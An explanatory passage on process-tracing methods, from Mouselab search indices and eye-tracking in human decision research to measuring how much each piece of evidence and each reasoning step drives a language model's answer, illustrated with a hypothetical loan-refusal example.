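$$\text{search index} = \frac{n_{\text{alternative}} - n_{\text{attribute}}}{n_{\text{alternative}} + n_{\text{attribute}}}$$

Someone who makes 6 alternative-based and 2 attribute-based transitions scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. The index runs from −1, when every counted transition is between options on the same attribute, to +1, when every counted transition is within one option.

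Different ways of deciding should leave different patterns of search. The following table draws on the strategies that Payne and colleagues simulated.

| Strategy | How the person decides | Expected order of search | Expected spread of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted additive | Multiplies each value by its importance, adds up the results and takes the highest total | By alternative | Even |
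| Equal weight | Adds up the values and ignores their importance | By alternative | Even |
| Satisficing | Takes the first option that is good enough on every attribute | By alternative | Uneven |
| Lexicographic | Takes the option that is best on the most important attribute | By attribute | Uneven |
| Elimination by aspects | Drops options that fall below a cutoff, one attribute at a time | By attribute | Uneven |
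| Majority of confirming dimensions | Compares options in pairs and keeps the one that wins on more attributes | By attribute | Even |

The index can separate a weighted additive strategy from a lexicographic one, but not from an equal weight one. A researcher might make that second distinction by checking how much time the person spent on the importance weights. People who let a strong attribute make up for a weak one (majority of confirming dimensions) and people who consider only one attribute (lexicographic) both get negative scores, so the researcher also needs to know how evenly each person searched to tell them apart.

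Another problem, which Böckenholt and Hynan pointed out in 1994, is that the index does not account for the shape of the grid. Suppose there are two gambles with four attributes each. From any box, three others belong to the same gamble and only one shows the same attribute of the other gamble. Someone who opened boxes at random would therefore make about three alternative-based transitions for every attribute-based one, and score about 0.5. In this grid, the score in the example above would not be evidence of a strategy. Böckenholt and Hynan devised a replacement index that corrects for the numbers of options and attributes.

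Researchers can still use the original index to detect changes in how people search when the grid stays the same. Payne and colleagues first used simulations to test which shortcuts work well in which problems. When the outcomes had similar probabilities, adding up the payoffs achieved 89% of the possible improvement over choosing at random. When the probabilities differed greatly, looking only at the payoffs for the most likely outcome achieved about 90%. The researchers then gave 16 students 40 decisions of both kinds. The students' average index fell from −0.12 with similar probabilities to −0.37 with very different ones, as an efficient decision-maker's index would.

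Time pressure had a less certain effect on the order of search. With a limit of 15 seconds, the students opened 16.7 boxes on average instead of 35.0 and spent 0.49 seconds on each instead of 0.67, but their index fell only from −0.22 to −0.28, a change that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. All these figures are averages, so they show that people adapted their search to the problem but don't identify the strategy behind any one decision.

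### Testing theories that predict the same choice

Search records are most useful when two theories predict the same choices but disagree about how people reach them. The priority heuristic, which Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig proposed in 2006, is a good example because it specifies the steps. For two gambles that can only win money, it works like this:

1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the maximum gain, choose the gamble with the higher minimum.
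2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the minimum gains. If they differ by at least ten percentage points, choose the gamble with the lower probability.
3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

Suppose gamble A offers a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, while gamble B offers a 90% chance of $60 and otherwise $5. The minimum gains differ by $5, less than a tenth of $100, so someone using the heuristic moves to the second step. The minimum gain has a 50% probability in A and 10% in B, so they choose B. Someone who calculated expected values would also choose B, because it is worth $54.50 on average and A is worth $50. But they would have to combine each payoff with its probability, whereas someone using the heuristic would compare the gambles one attribute at a time and never weigh $100 against $60.

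Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen (2008), in *Process Models Deserve Process Data*, used Mouselab to test the heuristic's steps. They translated it into a sequence of elementary operations, such as reading a value, and worked out what each implied for search. For example, people should look at the minimum outcomes more often and for longer than the maximum ones. Of 28 tests, 11 supported the heuristic, 3 went significantly in the opposite direction and 14 found no significant difference. Johnson and colleagues concluded that the heuristic captured some of the variation in attention to outcomes but failed to explain a major feature of the data, people's frequent moves between outcomes and their probabilities. (The 14 null results count for less, since an experiment can miss a real difference.)

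In their reply, *Postscript*, Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig agreed that the test of moves between outcomes and probabilities mattered more than the others. But they argued that people read all the information before they start to choose, which produces many of these moves whatever strategy they then use. By their count, the heuristic predicts that such moves make up between 42% and 50% of the total, while theories based on expected value or utility predict 57%. These predictions are much closer than one would expect from such different ways of deciding.

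They also objected to dividing the number of outcome-probability moves by the number of moves within one attribute and treating any ratio above 1 as evidence against heuristics. Excluding the initial reading, they expected a ratio of 4 from people who evaluate each gamble separately and 0.5 from people who compare attributes. If half the participants did each, the average of their individual ratios would be 2.25, but pooling everyone's moves before calculating the ratio would give 1.2.

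A later Mouselab experiment gave some support to both the heuristic and expected-value calculation. In *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues (2013), a team that included all three researchers who proposed the heuristic, gave 40 students 24 pairs of gambles with similar expected values. Moves between the gambles on the same attribute made up 23% to 26% of all moves. The heuristic had predicted 25% to 33%, and a generic model of expected-value calculation had predicted 14%. But the heuristic predicted poorly how often people would look at each item. Of ten specific comparisons, three favoured the heuristic, two favoured the expectation model and five favoured neither.

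Evidence from other methods also counts against the heuristic as a general account. Stewart, Hermens and Matthews found in *Eye Movements in Risky Choice* that eye movements varied little during a choice or from one choice to another, which fits neither the heuristic nor prospect theory, the best-known expectation model. Birnbaum (2010) designed choice problems for which the theories predict different choices, and found that most people combined several attributes. The search records therefore helped to show that the heuristic is incomplete, but did not establish any competing theory.

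### Looking is not the same as using

All these methods record what information a person acquired, but none directly records how much that information influenced the decision. A loan officer may open the postcode envelope and then disregard the postcode, so the record includes information that the decision did not depend on. The record can also omit information that mattered, as when an officer refuses a loan without opening the income envelope because she already knows that the applicant's employer closed last week.

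Pachur and colleagues found that how often people looked at an attribute was at best weakly related to its weight in the decision and depended more on how similar the options were. In the loan example, an officer might look back and forth between two almost identical incomes before concluding that income doesn't distinguish the applicants. The record would then show many looks at income, even though it made no difference to the choice.

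A record of search also does not show how people interpret what they read. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Kühberger analyse a well-known problem in which people choose between a sure option and a risky one, with the outcomes described either as gains or as losses. The two descriptions are equivalent but lead people to different choices. Two people could open the same boxes in the same order and still choose differently because the wording inside differed.

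Researchers might hope to identify people's strategies by learning which pattern of information search each strategy produces. If people who calculate expected values look at gambles in a characteristic way, the same pattern in someone else might mean that they calculate expected values too.

In *Inducing Thought Processes*, researchers recorded the eye movements of people choosing between gambles, either freely or under an instruction to maximise expected value or use a heuristic. Eye movements differed greatly between free and instructed choices. People choosing freely may have been using other strategies, or people may look at information differently when told which strategy to follow. In either case, patterns learned from instructed choices are an unreliable guide to free ones.

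A search record also covers only the cells that the researcher provided. In active information search, participants get a bare description of a problem and have to ask for anything else they want to know. Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Kühberger and Ranyard report that people in this situation often don't ask about probabilities, and ask instead how they could control the outcome. A grid with a column of probabilities may make probabilities seem more important to the decision than they would be without the grid.

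To find out what a decision depended on, researchers need to vary the information and see whether the choice changes, or use many choices to estimate how much weight each piece of information got, as in policy capturing.

### Whether attention drives preference or follows it

People tend to choose the option they have looked at more. Looking at an option might make it more attractive, or people might look longer at an option they already prefer, so gaze may not be a good measure of influence.

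In the well-known gaze-cascade effect, people's attention shifts towards an option just before they choose it. Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *How information availability interacts with visual attention during judgment and decision tasks*, cite this effect as a prominent example of evidence that attention actively influences decisions. Stewart and colleagues also found that people increasingly looked at the gamble they went on to choose. The timing alone doesn't show that attention influenced the choice, because people who had already made up their minds might also look at the chosen option once more.

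Researchers who think gaze affects choice also disagree about how. Looking at an option might amplify its value or add a fixed bonus. Suppose one snack is worth 10 points to someone and another is worth 2. If a long look amplifies value by a tenth, it adds 1 point to the first snack and 0.2 to the second. A fixed bonus would add the same amount to both. *Gaze Amplifies Value in Decision Making*, described in Neuroscience News' *What Are You Looking At?* (2018), compared these accounts using six eye-tracking studies of 20 to 45 people each. As its title indicates, it favoured amplification. That result doesn't by itself rule out that preference influences gaze. To rule that out, an experimenter would need to control what people look at.

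Evidence also suggests that what people value guides where they look. In *Learning affects top down and bottom up modulation of eye movements*, Orquin, Bagger and Mueller Loose (2013) had people make repeated choices with information in three layouts. Over time, participants learned to look at items that mattered to them and ignore those that didn't. The layout also affected where they looked, though less as they gained experience. A long fixation can therefore reflect the importance of the information, its position on the screen, or a preference that has already formed.

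The review *Attention and choice* (2013) compared the eye-movement evidence with four families of decision theory. Most made some correct predictions, but none adequately explained the role of attention. An early preference may well attract attention, which then strengthens the preference. If so, total looking time reflects both causes and effects of the decision, and the last looks before a choice are especially hard to interpret.

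### Combining search records with verbal reports

Payne's 1976 study combined an information board with thinking aloud. People used more shortcuts as the number of options grew, and some eliminated options until only a few remained, then compared those more fully. With both methods, a researcher might see from the search record that a loan officer stopped opening an applicant's envelopes after seeing the repayment history, and learn from the transcript that the officer rejects anyone with two missed payments, or that another applicant already looked better. *The Effects of Task Size and Similarity on the Decision Behavior* later used both methods with experienced bank loan officers, varying the amount of information and the similarity of the loan profiles to test whether experts change strategies as consumers do.

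Transcripts and search records sometimes agree. In a 1989 study of property decisions, Montgomery and Svenson found that people thinking aloud gave more attention to the option they eventually chose, and evaluated it more positively, well before they chose it. Eye-tracking studies find a similar bias in gaze, but eye movements can't show the favourable evaluations found in the transcripts.

In other cases, the methods give different results about how people decide. Brandstätter and colleagues describe a 1983 study by Russo and Dosher that found attribute-by-attribute processing in roughly half of the eye-fixation patterns but in more than two-thirds of the coded verbal reports. Comparing several studies, they suggest that verbal protocols give the most evidence of such processing and Mouselab the least, with eye-tracking in between. The evidence for the priority heuristic fits this pattern.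 When Brandstätter and Gussmack analysed verbal protocols, people most often mentioned the reason that, according to the heuristic, should determine the choice, whereas the Mouselab results were mixed.

When a search record and a verbal report disagree, at least one of them is misleading as a guide to the decision process, but we can't tell which from the disagreement alone. Verbal reports may overstate simple comparisons, because "this one pays more" is easy to say, while a rough impression of a payoff and its probability together is hard to put into words. Search records may understate them, because people who read a grid option by option make many moves within each option before they begin to compare.

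Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Kühberger and Ranyard suspect that researchers resolve such conflicts too quickly. They think that if people's choices in an experiment fit prospect theory but their spoken thoughts rarely referred to gains, losses or probabilities, most researchers would dismiss the transcripts. They argue that when a theory claims to describe the process, evidence about the process should count as much as the choices do. They also want researchers to check verbal reports against behaviour and non-verbal measures, and recommend combining methods so that each can make up for some of the others' weaknesses. InterActive Process Tracing, for example, combines active information search, which shows what people want to know, with Mouselab, which shows what they look up, and retrospective reports, in which they say how they used it.

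### What would count as the equivalent in a language model

The loan model has its whole file available at every step, so a record of what it had access to would be the same for every piece of evidence and every token. An AI agent that has to request documents one at a time would leave something like a search record, but a request for the repayment history still wouldn't show that the decision depended on it.

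A trace that measured how much processing each piece of evidence received would be closer to eye-tracking, and could mislead in the same way. The network might process the applicant's income extensively without the income affecting the decision, just as an officer can study two similar incomes and then decide on other grounds. To test stated reasons, a model trace has to estimate directly how much the refusal depended on the income or the note.

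## How an importance trajectory is computed for a language model

An importance trajectory for the loan model requires a score for each of E1 to E4 at every sentence of the reasoning and at the verdict. Some methods estimate these scores from the network's internal workings during a single run. Others edit the text and measure how the output changes.

### Attention weights

Attention is the operation that moves information between positions in a language model. Each layer contains many attention heads. At each position, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that position and all earlier ones, then adds up vectors from those positions, each multiplied by its weight:

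$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} p_{ij} v_j$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $v_j$ is the vector from position $j$. If the tokens of the reviewer's note get a combined weight of 0.6 just before the model writes "decline", the note has most of the weight in that head's sum.

The model has to compute these attention weights anyway, so recording them takes almost no extra work, but there are a lot of them. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied a reasoning model with 48 layers and 40 heads in each layer. They found that some heads consistently concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and that these heads tend to favour the same ones. More direct measurements showed that the favoured sentences also tended to have larger effects on later text, but the average correlation was only 0.22.

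A large attention weight does not always mean a large effect, because the vector it multiplies may be tiny or later layers may not use it. A small weight on the note can also mislead, because the model may have moved the gist of the note to the positions of a later sentence and then attended to that sentence instead. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, warn that attention scores do not directly measure the causal influence of input tokens.

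### Gradients

Liu and colleagues use gradients, which describe how fast the output changes when someone nudges the input. The network represents each input token as a vector, $x_t$, and ends with a vector, $y$, from which it calculates the probabilities of the next token. The matrix $J_t = \partial y / \partial x_t$ contains the rates at which each part of $y$ changes with each part of $x_t$. The researcher chooses a direction $v$ that represents the property of interest, and the score is:

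$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert v^{\top} J_t \rVert_2$$

The score for token $t$ is the largest change in the chosen direction, per unit of nudge, that a tiny nudge to that token could produce. One backward pass, the calculation that computes gradients during training, scores every input token for one output token, so a trajectory takes one backward pass for each token the model wrote.

Liu and colleagues offer three choices of $v$. Semantic Scope tracks the network's raw score for a particular next word, Fisher Scope tracks the direction that most changes the whole set of next-token probabilities, and Temperature Scope tracks how confident the prediction is. In one example, Semantic Scope traced the prediction that a person was a "liberal" to the word "Columbia" and the prediction "conservative" to "the South".

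The raw score for "decline" can rise without making declining more likely if the score for "approve" rises by the same amount. A researcher who wants to know why the loan model declined rather than approved could choose a $v$ that represents the difference between the two scores.

A gradient measures the effect of a small change to an input, which can be quite different from the effect of removing it. The network's response may have levelled off, so that weakening the note slightly changes nothing even though removing it would reverse the decision. Liu and colleagues tested for this kind of error by replacing the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measuring how far the log probability of the correct next token fell. Their method generally matched or beat older gradient methods on this test. But its importance scores are never negative, so they can't distinguish a note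 that favoured refusal from an income that counted against it.

### Deleting evidence

A more direct approach is to delete the note and measure how far the log probability of the refusal falls. This works badly when two pieces of evidence can substitute for each other. Suppose the file contains only the repayment history and the note, and the log probability of refusal is −2.0 with neither, −0.2 with either one, and −0.1 with both. Adding either piece to an empty file raises the log probability by 1.8, but deleting either from the full file lowers it by only 0.1, so deletion alone makes both look unimportant. Averaging the two changes gives each piece (1.8 + 0.1)/2 = 0.95, and these add up to the whole difference of 1.9 between the empty and full files.

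With more pieces, researchers can average over every combination of the others. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, does this with a measure called the Banzhaf value:

$$\beta_a = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{a\}} \left[ v(S \cup \{a\}) - v(S) \right]$$

Here $N$ is the set of $n$ pieces, $S$ is any combination that leaves out piece $a$, and $v(S)$ is the log probability of the answer when the prompt contains only $S$. The better-known Shapley value averages the same differences with different weights. With four pieces, there are eight combinations of the other three, and the Banzhaf value gives each a weight of 1/8. The Shapley value gives 1/4 each to the empty combination and the one with all three, and 1/12 to each of the other six. Shapley values always add up to the difference in $v$ between the full prompt and the empty one, while Banzhaf values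 generally don't.

Valencia-Clavijo studied anchoring, people's tendency to give an estimate close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Each prompt had four fields: a scene such as a spinning wheel, the number it landed on, a question comparing that number with some percentage, and a request for an estimate. There were only 16 combinations of fields, so Valencia-Clavijo could calculate the values exactly for six small open models and for every answer from 0% to 100%.

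Higher anchors generally raised the models' estimates. In GPT-Neo-125M, the estimates usually rose even though the measured contribution of the anchor fell. This can happen because the contribution is an average over all 101 possible answers, so it reflects whether the anchor made percentage answers more likely in general, while the estimate depends on which answers became more likely relative to the others. A researcher therefore has to choose the target carefully. For the loan, that means scoring the verdict the model gave and perhaps comparing it with the alternative.

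The number of combinations doubles with each extra piece. Four pieces require 16 prompts and twenty require more than a million, so researchers have to sample combinations or delete one piece at a time for a long file.

### AttriCoT

Wei and colleagues use a method called AttriCoT to score each pair of earlier and later units of text. In their experiments, a unit of the prompt was a sentence or a line, and a unit of the output was a block of text between blank lines. They merged neighbouring blocks when the reasoning contained more than 100 blocks.

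Each output unit has its own equation, which the researchers call a structural equation because its terms represent causes:

$$\bar{\ell}_t = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \alpha_{s,t}\, I(x_s) + \sum_{\tau=1}^{t-1} \beta_{\tau,t}\, I(y_\tau) + \gamma_t + u_t$$

The left side is the average log probability of the tokens in output unit $t$. On the right side, $x_s$ is one of the $S$ units of the prompt and $y_\tau$ is an earlier unit of the output. The indicator $I$ is 1 if the unit is present and 0 if the researcher has deleted it. The coefficient $\alpha_{s,t}$ is the importance of prompt unit $s$ for output unit $t$, and $\beta_{\tau,t}$ is the importance of earlier output unit $\tau$. The constant $\gamma_t$ and the error $u_t$ account for the rest of the log probability. If each piece of evidence in the loan file is one unit, the importance trajectory of E4 is the series $\alpha_{4,1}, \alpha_{4,2},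 \alpha_{4,3}$ and so on.

To estimate the coefficients, AttriCoT deletes one unit at a time, runs the model over the rest of the original text, and records the log probability of every token. Each run takes little compute because the model generates no new text, and a single run measures the deletion's effect on all later units. A loan file with 4 units and a response with 20 would take 24 runs, plus one for the intact text. Linear regression then finds the coefficients that best fit the results.

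In the standard version, which Wei and colleagues used, researchers delete one unit at a time and put no penalty on large coefficients. Each regression coefficient then equals the drop in average log probability after that deletion, so the scores can be computed without a regression. If a sentence's log probability averages −0.8 per token with the note in the prompt and −1.3 without it, the note's score is 0.5. The regression matters in a version that also deletes pairs of units, which takes more computation and did only slightly better.

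Averaging over tokens stops long units from getting high scores just because they are long, but it also dilutes effects on single tokens. If the note changes the log probability of one token in a twenty-token sentence by 2.0 and doesn't affect the others, the sentence's score is only 0.1.

Wei and colleagues evaluated AttriCoT on four open reasoning models and five datasets covering mathematics, general knowledge, science and logic puzzles. For each output unit, they deleted the highest-ranked earlier units, up to 20% of the total, and measured how far the output unit's log probability fell, with a bigger fall indicating a better ranking. AttriCoT beat the other methods that needed similar amounts of compute in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. Its closest competitor, a method from *Thought Anchors*, also deletes sentences one at a time but measures changes in the probabilities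 of all possible next tokens, instead of only the ones the model wrote.

AttriCoT scored 217 and the *Thought Anchors* method scored 182 on mathematical word problems with one 14-billion-parameter model. Language models that only read the text and ranked the units scored at most 154, and the model that had written the reasoning scored at most 118. A variant of AttriCoT that needed less compute and altered attention weights in only one layer scored 111.

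This test somewhat favours AttriCoT, because AttriCoT ranks units by the drop that follows a deletion, and the test then deletes them and measures the same kind of drop. The test shows that the effects of single deletions are a good guide to the effects of larger ones, but it doesn't show whether either kind of deletion measures what the model used in its original run.

### Does reliance on the prompt rise again late in the reasoning?

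Wei and colleagues also used the scores to study how much models rely on the prompt as they reason. Their "input ratio" divides the average size of the prompt units' scores by the average for all earlier units, including the model's own reasoning. The ratio was high at the start, fell gradually until between 20% and 40% of the way through the output, then rose to a peak between 50% and 80%. The peak came later on harder problems. Wei and colleagues suggest, but have not yet confirmed, that models first process the question, then build on their own reasoning, and finally return to the question to check an answer.

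The way the ratio is calculated could cause some of the later rise, even if the model does not start relying on the prompt more. Suppose four prompt units each score 0.1, the most recent reasoning step scores 0.5, and all earlier steps score 0. After four reasoning steps, the average over all eight units is 0.11 and the ratio is 0.9. After sixteen steps, the average over all twenty units is 0.045 and the ratio is 2.2. The ratio rises because the additional old, unimportant steps lower the average, while reliance on the prompt stays the same. Real scores behave somewhat like this, since Wei and colleagues found that a reasoning step's importance drops quickly over the next few steps. For the loan case, following the note's own scores would be safer than using this kind of ratio.

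### Why the reasoning gets most of the credit

The loan model may write "On balance, this application should be refused" before it gives its verdict. "Decline" is then almost certain, whatever the file contains. Methods that hold the reasoning fixed when explaining the verdict will therefore tend to attribute the verdict to the reasoning, even if that reasoning depended entirely on the prompt.

*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies an existing method, which traces relevance backwards through the network, to a model that had to find several items in a long text. When the model answered directly, the method assigned about 80% of the relevance to text the model had generated itself. When the model reasoned first, that share rose to over 90%. The researchers also ranked the prompt tokens alone. The share of relevant tokens that appeared in the top tenth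 fell from 26% to 9% when the model reasoned first, so the reasoning also made the ranking within the prompt less accurate.

Their own method, FlashTrace, passes the credit back. It relies on the fact that the network's vector at each position is a sum of contributions from other positions and from parts of the network. If $y$ is the whole vector and $z$ is one contribution, the importance of $z$ is:

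$$\max\left(0,\ \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z \rVert_1\right)$$

The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If that sum is 10 with the contribution and 7 without it, the contribution scores 3. If removing the contribution makes the sum larger, the score is 0.

FlashTrace first applies this measure, layer by layer, to the final answer, which gives every earlier token a share of the credit. It then treats the reasoning tokens as a new target, weighted by the credit they have just received, and works out which earlier tokens contributed to them. With one such extra pass, the final credit for the prompt is:

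$$w = w^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w^{(1)}$$

Here $w^{(0)}$ is the credit that goes directly from the answer to the prompt, $\rho_0$ is the fraction that goes to the reasoning, and $w^{(1)}$ is the prompt's share of the credit for that reasoning. Some credit still stops at earlier reasoning, and further passes can trace it, but Pan and colleagues found that one pass was usually enough.

FlashTrace is fast because it adds up the target tokens before comparing anything with them, instead of doing a separate calculation for each. For a target of 5,000 tokens, it took under 20 seconds, while the fastest competing method took more than 38 minutes. It also found more of the relevant evidence in most tests. When the model had to follow a chain of variable assignments, FlashTrace placed 51% to 76% of the relevant prompt tokens in the top tenth of its ranking, and no competing method exceeded 26%. But when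 the model had to retrieve eight items at once from a long text, FlashTrace found only 7.5% of the relevant tokens.

### The loan case in numbers

Suppose a researcher keeps the loan model's reasoning fixed, deletes one piece of evidence at a time, and finds that the log probability of the refusal falls by 0.1 without the income (E1), 0.2 without the repayment history (E2), 0.1 without the postcode (E3) and 1.5 without the reviewer's note (E4). These drops add up to 1.9, so the note has 79% of the direct importance.

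The researcher then deletes the last sentence of the reasoning, and the log probability of the refusal falls by 1.0. Deleting each of the four pieces of evidence in turn lowers the log probability of that sentence by 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.9. The researcher can divide the sentence's 1.0 among the four pieces in proportion to these drops, so the repayment history gets 0.6/1.8 of it, or 0.33.

| Evidence | Direct drop in the verdict | Share of direct importance | Score for the last sentence | Credit passed back | Combined credit | Combined share |
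|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1, income | 0.1 | 5% | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 7% |
| E2, repayment history | 0.2 | 11% | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 18% |
| E3, postcode | 0.1 | 5% | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 5% |
| E4, reviewer's note | 1.5 | 79% | 0.9 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 69% |
| Total | 1.9 | 100% | 1.8 | 1.00 | 2.90 | 100% |

(The combined shares add up to 99% because of rounding.)

This is FlashTrace's rule for combining credit, applied here to deletion scores. The sentence has 1.0 of the 2.9 total credit, so $\rho_0$ is 34%. The scores of 0.2 to 0.9 serve only as proportions, because they measure changes in the probability of a sentence and can't meaningfully be added to changes in the probability of the verdict.

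The repayment history's importance rises most after the adjustment, because the history had little direct effect on the verdict but a considerable effect on the sentence before the verdict. The note is still the most important piece of evidence in both calculations, though the model's reasoning never mentions it.

### Direct and total effects

The 1.5 in the table is the note's direct effect, with the written reasoning $r$ held fixed:

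$$\text{direct effect} = \log P(\text{decline} \mid x, r) - \log P(\text{decline} \mid x_{-4}, r)$$

Here $x$ is the whole prompt and $x_{-4}$ is the prompt without the note. For the total effect, the model reasons afresh, so the probability of refusal becomes an average over all the reasoning it might write:

$$P(\text{decline} \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(\text{decline} \mid x, r)$$

$$\text{total effect} = \log P(\text{decline} \mid x) - \log P(\text{decline} \mid x_{-4})$$

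Researchers estimate the total effect by sampling some of the model's possible reasoning, because there is too much to add up in full. If the model refuses in 90 of 100 samples with the note and 10 of 100 without it, the estimate is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

The combined credit in the table includes influence that passed through the reasoning, but it does not estimate the total effect, because the calculation uses only the text that the model happened to write. Without the repayment history, the model might write that an applicant with no record is a risk, and refuse as often as before. The total effect of the history would then be roughly zero, despite its combined credit of 0.53. Or the model might raise no objection and approve the loan, which would make the total effect much larger. Finding out which would happen requires running the model again without the history.

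Chang (2026) explains in *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)* that both kinds of effect have drawbacks. Editing the text while keeping what follows produces a combination the model would not have written, but resampling after an edit often produces quite different reasoning that is hard to compare with the original. As a compromise, Chang leaves the text unchanged and blocks the model's attention to one earlier chunk at a few points where the model seems most uncertain. This measures a kind of direct effect at those points, but Chang applies it only to chunks of reasoning, not to the prompt.

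### Resampling the reasoning

Resampling can also measure the importance of a single sentence in the reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues had the model continue a response 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it. In the first set, the model sometimes wrote nearly the same sentence again, which reveals little about what would happen without it, so they kept only the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning. The sentence's importance is the difference between the distribution of final answers in those continuations and the distribution in the second set.

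In one problem, the model was asked how many binary digits are needed to write the hexadecimal number 66666. It began by counting four binary digits for each of the five hexadecimal digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. Between the sixth and twelfth sentences, the model became less and less likely to answer correctly. The thirteenth sentence introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and the chance of a correct answer rose sharply. Researchers who instead force the model to answer immediately after this sentence would miss its importance, because the model would not yet have done the calculation that the sentence leads to.

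Across 20 responses to difficult mathematics problems, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt tended to affect the answer more than sentences that carried out calculations. If an earlier plan makes an essential calculation inevitable, resampling will attribute the calculation's effect to the plan.

The method takes a lot of compute, because the responses averaged 144 sentences and each response required over 14,000 continuations. Bogdan and colleagues also tried measuring direct effects with less compute, by blocking all attention to a sentence and recording how the probabilities of later tokens changed. The results correlated with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 responses, but the average correlation was only 0.20. It rose to 0.34 for sentences less than five apart, where direct effects should make up more of the total.

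### Following the probability of the answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, also resample, but they borrow their measure from reinforcement learning. The value of a partial response is the probability that the model will end with a particular answer if it continues from there. The advantage of a step is the change in value when the model adds it:

$$A(s_t, a_t) = V(s_t \circ a_t) - V(s_t)$$

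Here $s_t$ is the prompt with the reasoning so far, $a_t$ is the next step, and $s_t \circ a_t$ is the two joined together. If the loan model has a 60% chance of refusing before it writes about the missed repayments and a 90% chance afterwards, that step has an advantage of 0.3. The target can be the correct answer or the answer the model originally gave. The second target suits the loan case, which may have no agreed correct answer.

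Du and colleagues collected 1,800 responses to mathematics problems from each of three Qwen3 models, ranging from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They also studied the smallest model in thinking mode, in which it reasons at much greater length. At every step, they sampled 50 continuations and counted how many reached the target answer.

Fifty samples are too few to judge a single step. Two estimates based on 50 samples each may have to differ by as much as 0.28 before a statistical test reliably detects the difference, and a response can have hundreds of steps. Du and colleagues therefore assumed that the value stays level for a while and then jumps, and used an algorithm to find the jumps, or changepoints. A level stretch of 25 steps contains 1,250 samples, which together are enough to detect much smaller changes. They called a step consequential if a jump occurred at exactly that step and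 had at least a 95% probability of being larger than 0.1.

By this standard, only about 2% of the steps of the smallest model without thinking mode were consequential. The method's main weakness is that it can attribute a gradual change to a single step. In simulations where the value climbed evenly over five steps, the method labelled one of them consequential 81% of the time. The researchers estimate that 4% to 13% of real responses contain such gradual climbs.

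They also sorted responses by how the probability of a correct answer changed from step to step. In some responses it climbed, suddenly or gradually, and in others it dipped and recovered, rose and then fell, or never became high. In the rest, it was above one half at every step. These made up 24% of the smallest model's responses without thinking mode and 61% with it.

Du and colleagues conclude that thinking mode helps mainly by ensuring that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". That seems too strong. The probability at the first step already takes into account the reasoning still to come, so a high value means the model will probably reach the right answer, but it may well need that reasoning to do so. The researchers also excluded thinking responses of more than 600 steps, about a fifth of the total, which may have included many of the hardest problems.

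Influential hints can also make consequential steps less common. Du and colleagues gave the smallest model, in thinking mode, 100 moral dilemmas with and without a cue suggesting an answer. The share of responses containing a consequential step was 58% without the cue and 15% with it. When given the cue, the model agreed with it 95% of the time. In one example, the model was almost certain from the start to give its eventual answer, so no later step could make much difference.

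The reviewer's note might work the same way. If it makes refusal nearly certain before the model has written a word, every sentence of the reasoning will have an advantage close to zero, including any sentence that mentions the note. To detect the note's influence, a researcher would have to compare the value at the start of the reasoning with and without the note. The difference is the total effect, expressed as a change in probability.

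### Finding the important steps by reading

Measuring the importance of each step is useful because even a careful reader cannot always tell which steps mattered. Du and colleagues describe a geometry problem in which the model twice considers whether it has made a mistake, in two sentences that look equally important. One made no difference to the probability of the final answer, while the other led the model to find a sign error and raised that probability from about 52% to 94%.

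In a more general test of this, language models rated the advantage of each step from the text alone. Each model's score measured how well its ratings placed the rare consequential steps at the top of the list. Random guessing would score about 0.02. Even a perfect judge would score below 1 because the measured advantages contain sampling error, and a cautious estimate of the achievable score is between 0.5 and 0.65. On the main test problems, the best judge scored one ninth of the achievable score.

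Training models specifically for the task helped mainly with responses that ended in a wrong answer. The trained models scored between 0.28 and 0.30 on those responses and at most 0.10 on correct ones. Du and colleagues suspect that wrong answers are easier partly because the consequential step is often the one that states the answer. These results concern steps in mathematical reasoning, and evidence in a prompt might be easier to judge. Still, they are a reason to measure importance instead of relying on how important a sentence sounds.

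### What access each method needs

| Method | Main cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | One run over the text | The network's internal states |
| Gradients | One backward pass per output token | The network's internal states |
| FlashTrace | Roughly one run for each pass | The network's internal states |
| Deleting one piece at a time (AttriCoT) | One run per unit, with no new text | Log probabilities for text the researcher supplies |
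| Averaging over all combinations | $2^n$ runs for $n$ pieces, with no new text | Log probabilities for text the researcher supplies |
| Resampling from points in the reasoning | 50 or 100 continuations per step | The full reasoning, and the ability to continue from a partial response |
| Deleting evidence and starting again | Perhaps 100 new responses per piece | Final answers only |

Anyone with an open model and enough computing power can meet these requirements. With a closed model, the provider decides what customers receive. Wei and colleagues call AttriCoT a black-box method because it does not access the network's internal states, but it still needs log probabilities for the original prompt and response. An interface that reports log probabilities only for newly generated tokens would not be enough. An interface that shows a summary of the reasoning would not be enough either, because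 the researcher could not hold the actual reasoning fixed. Valencia-Clavijo lists access to log probabilities among the limitations of the anchoring study for the same reason.

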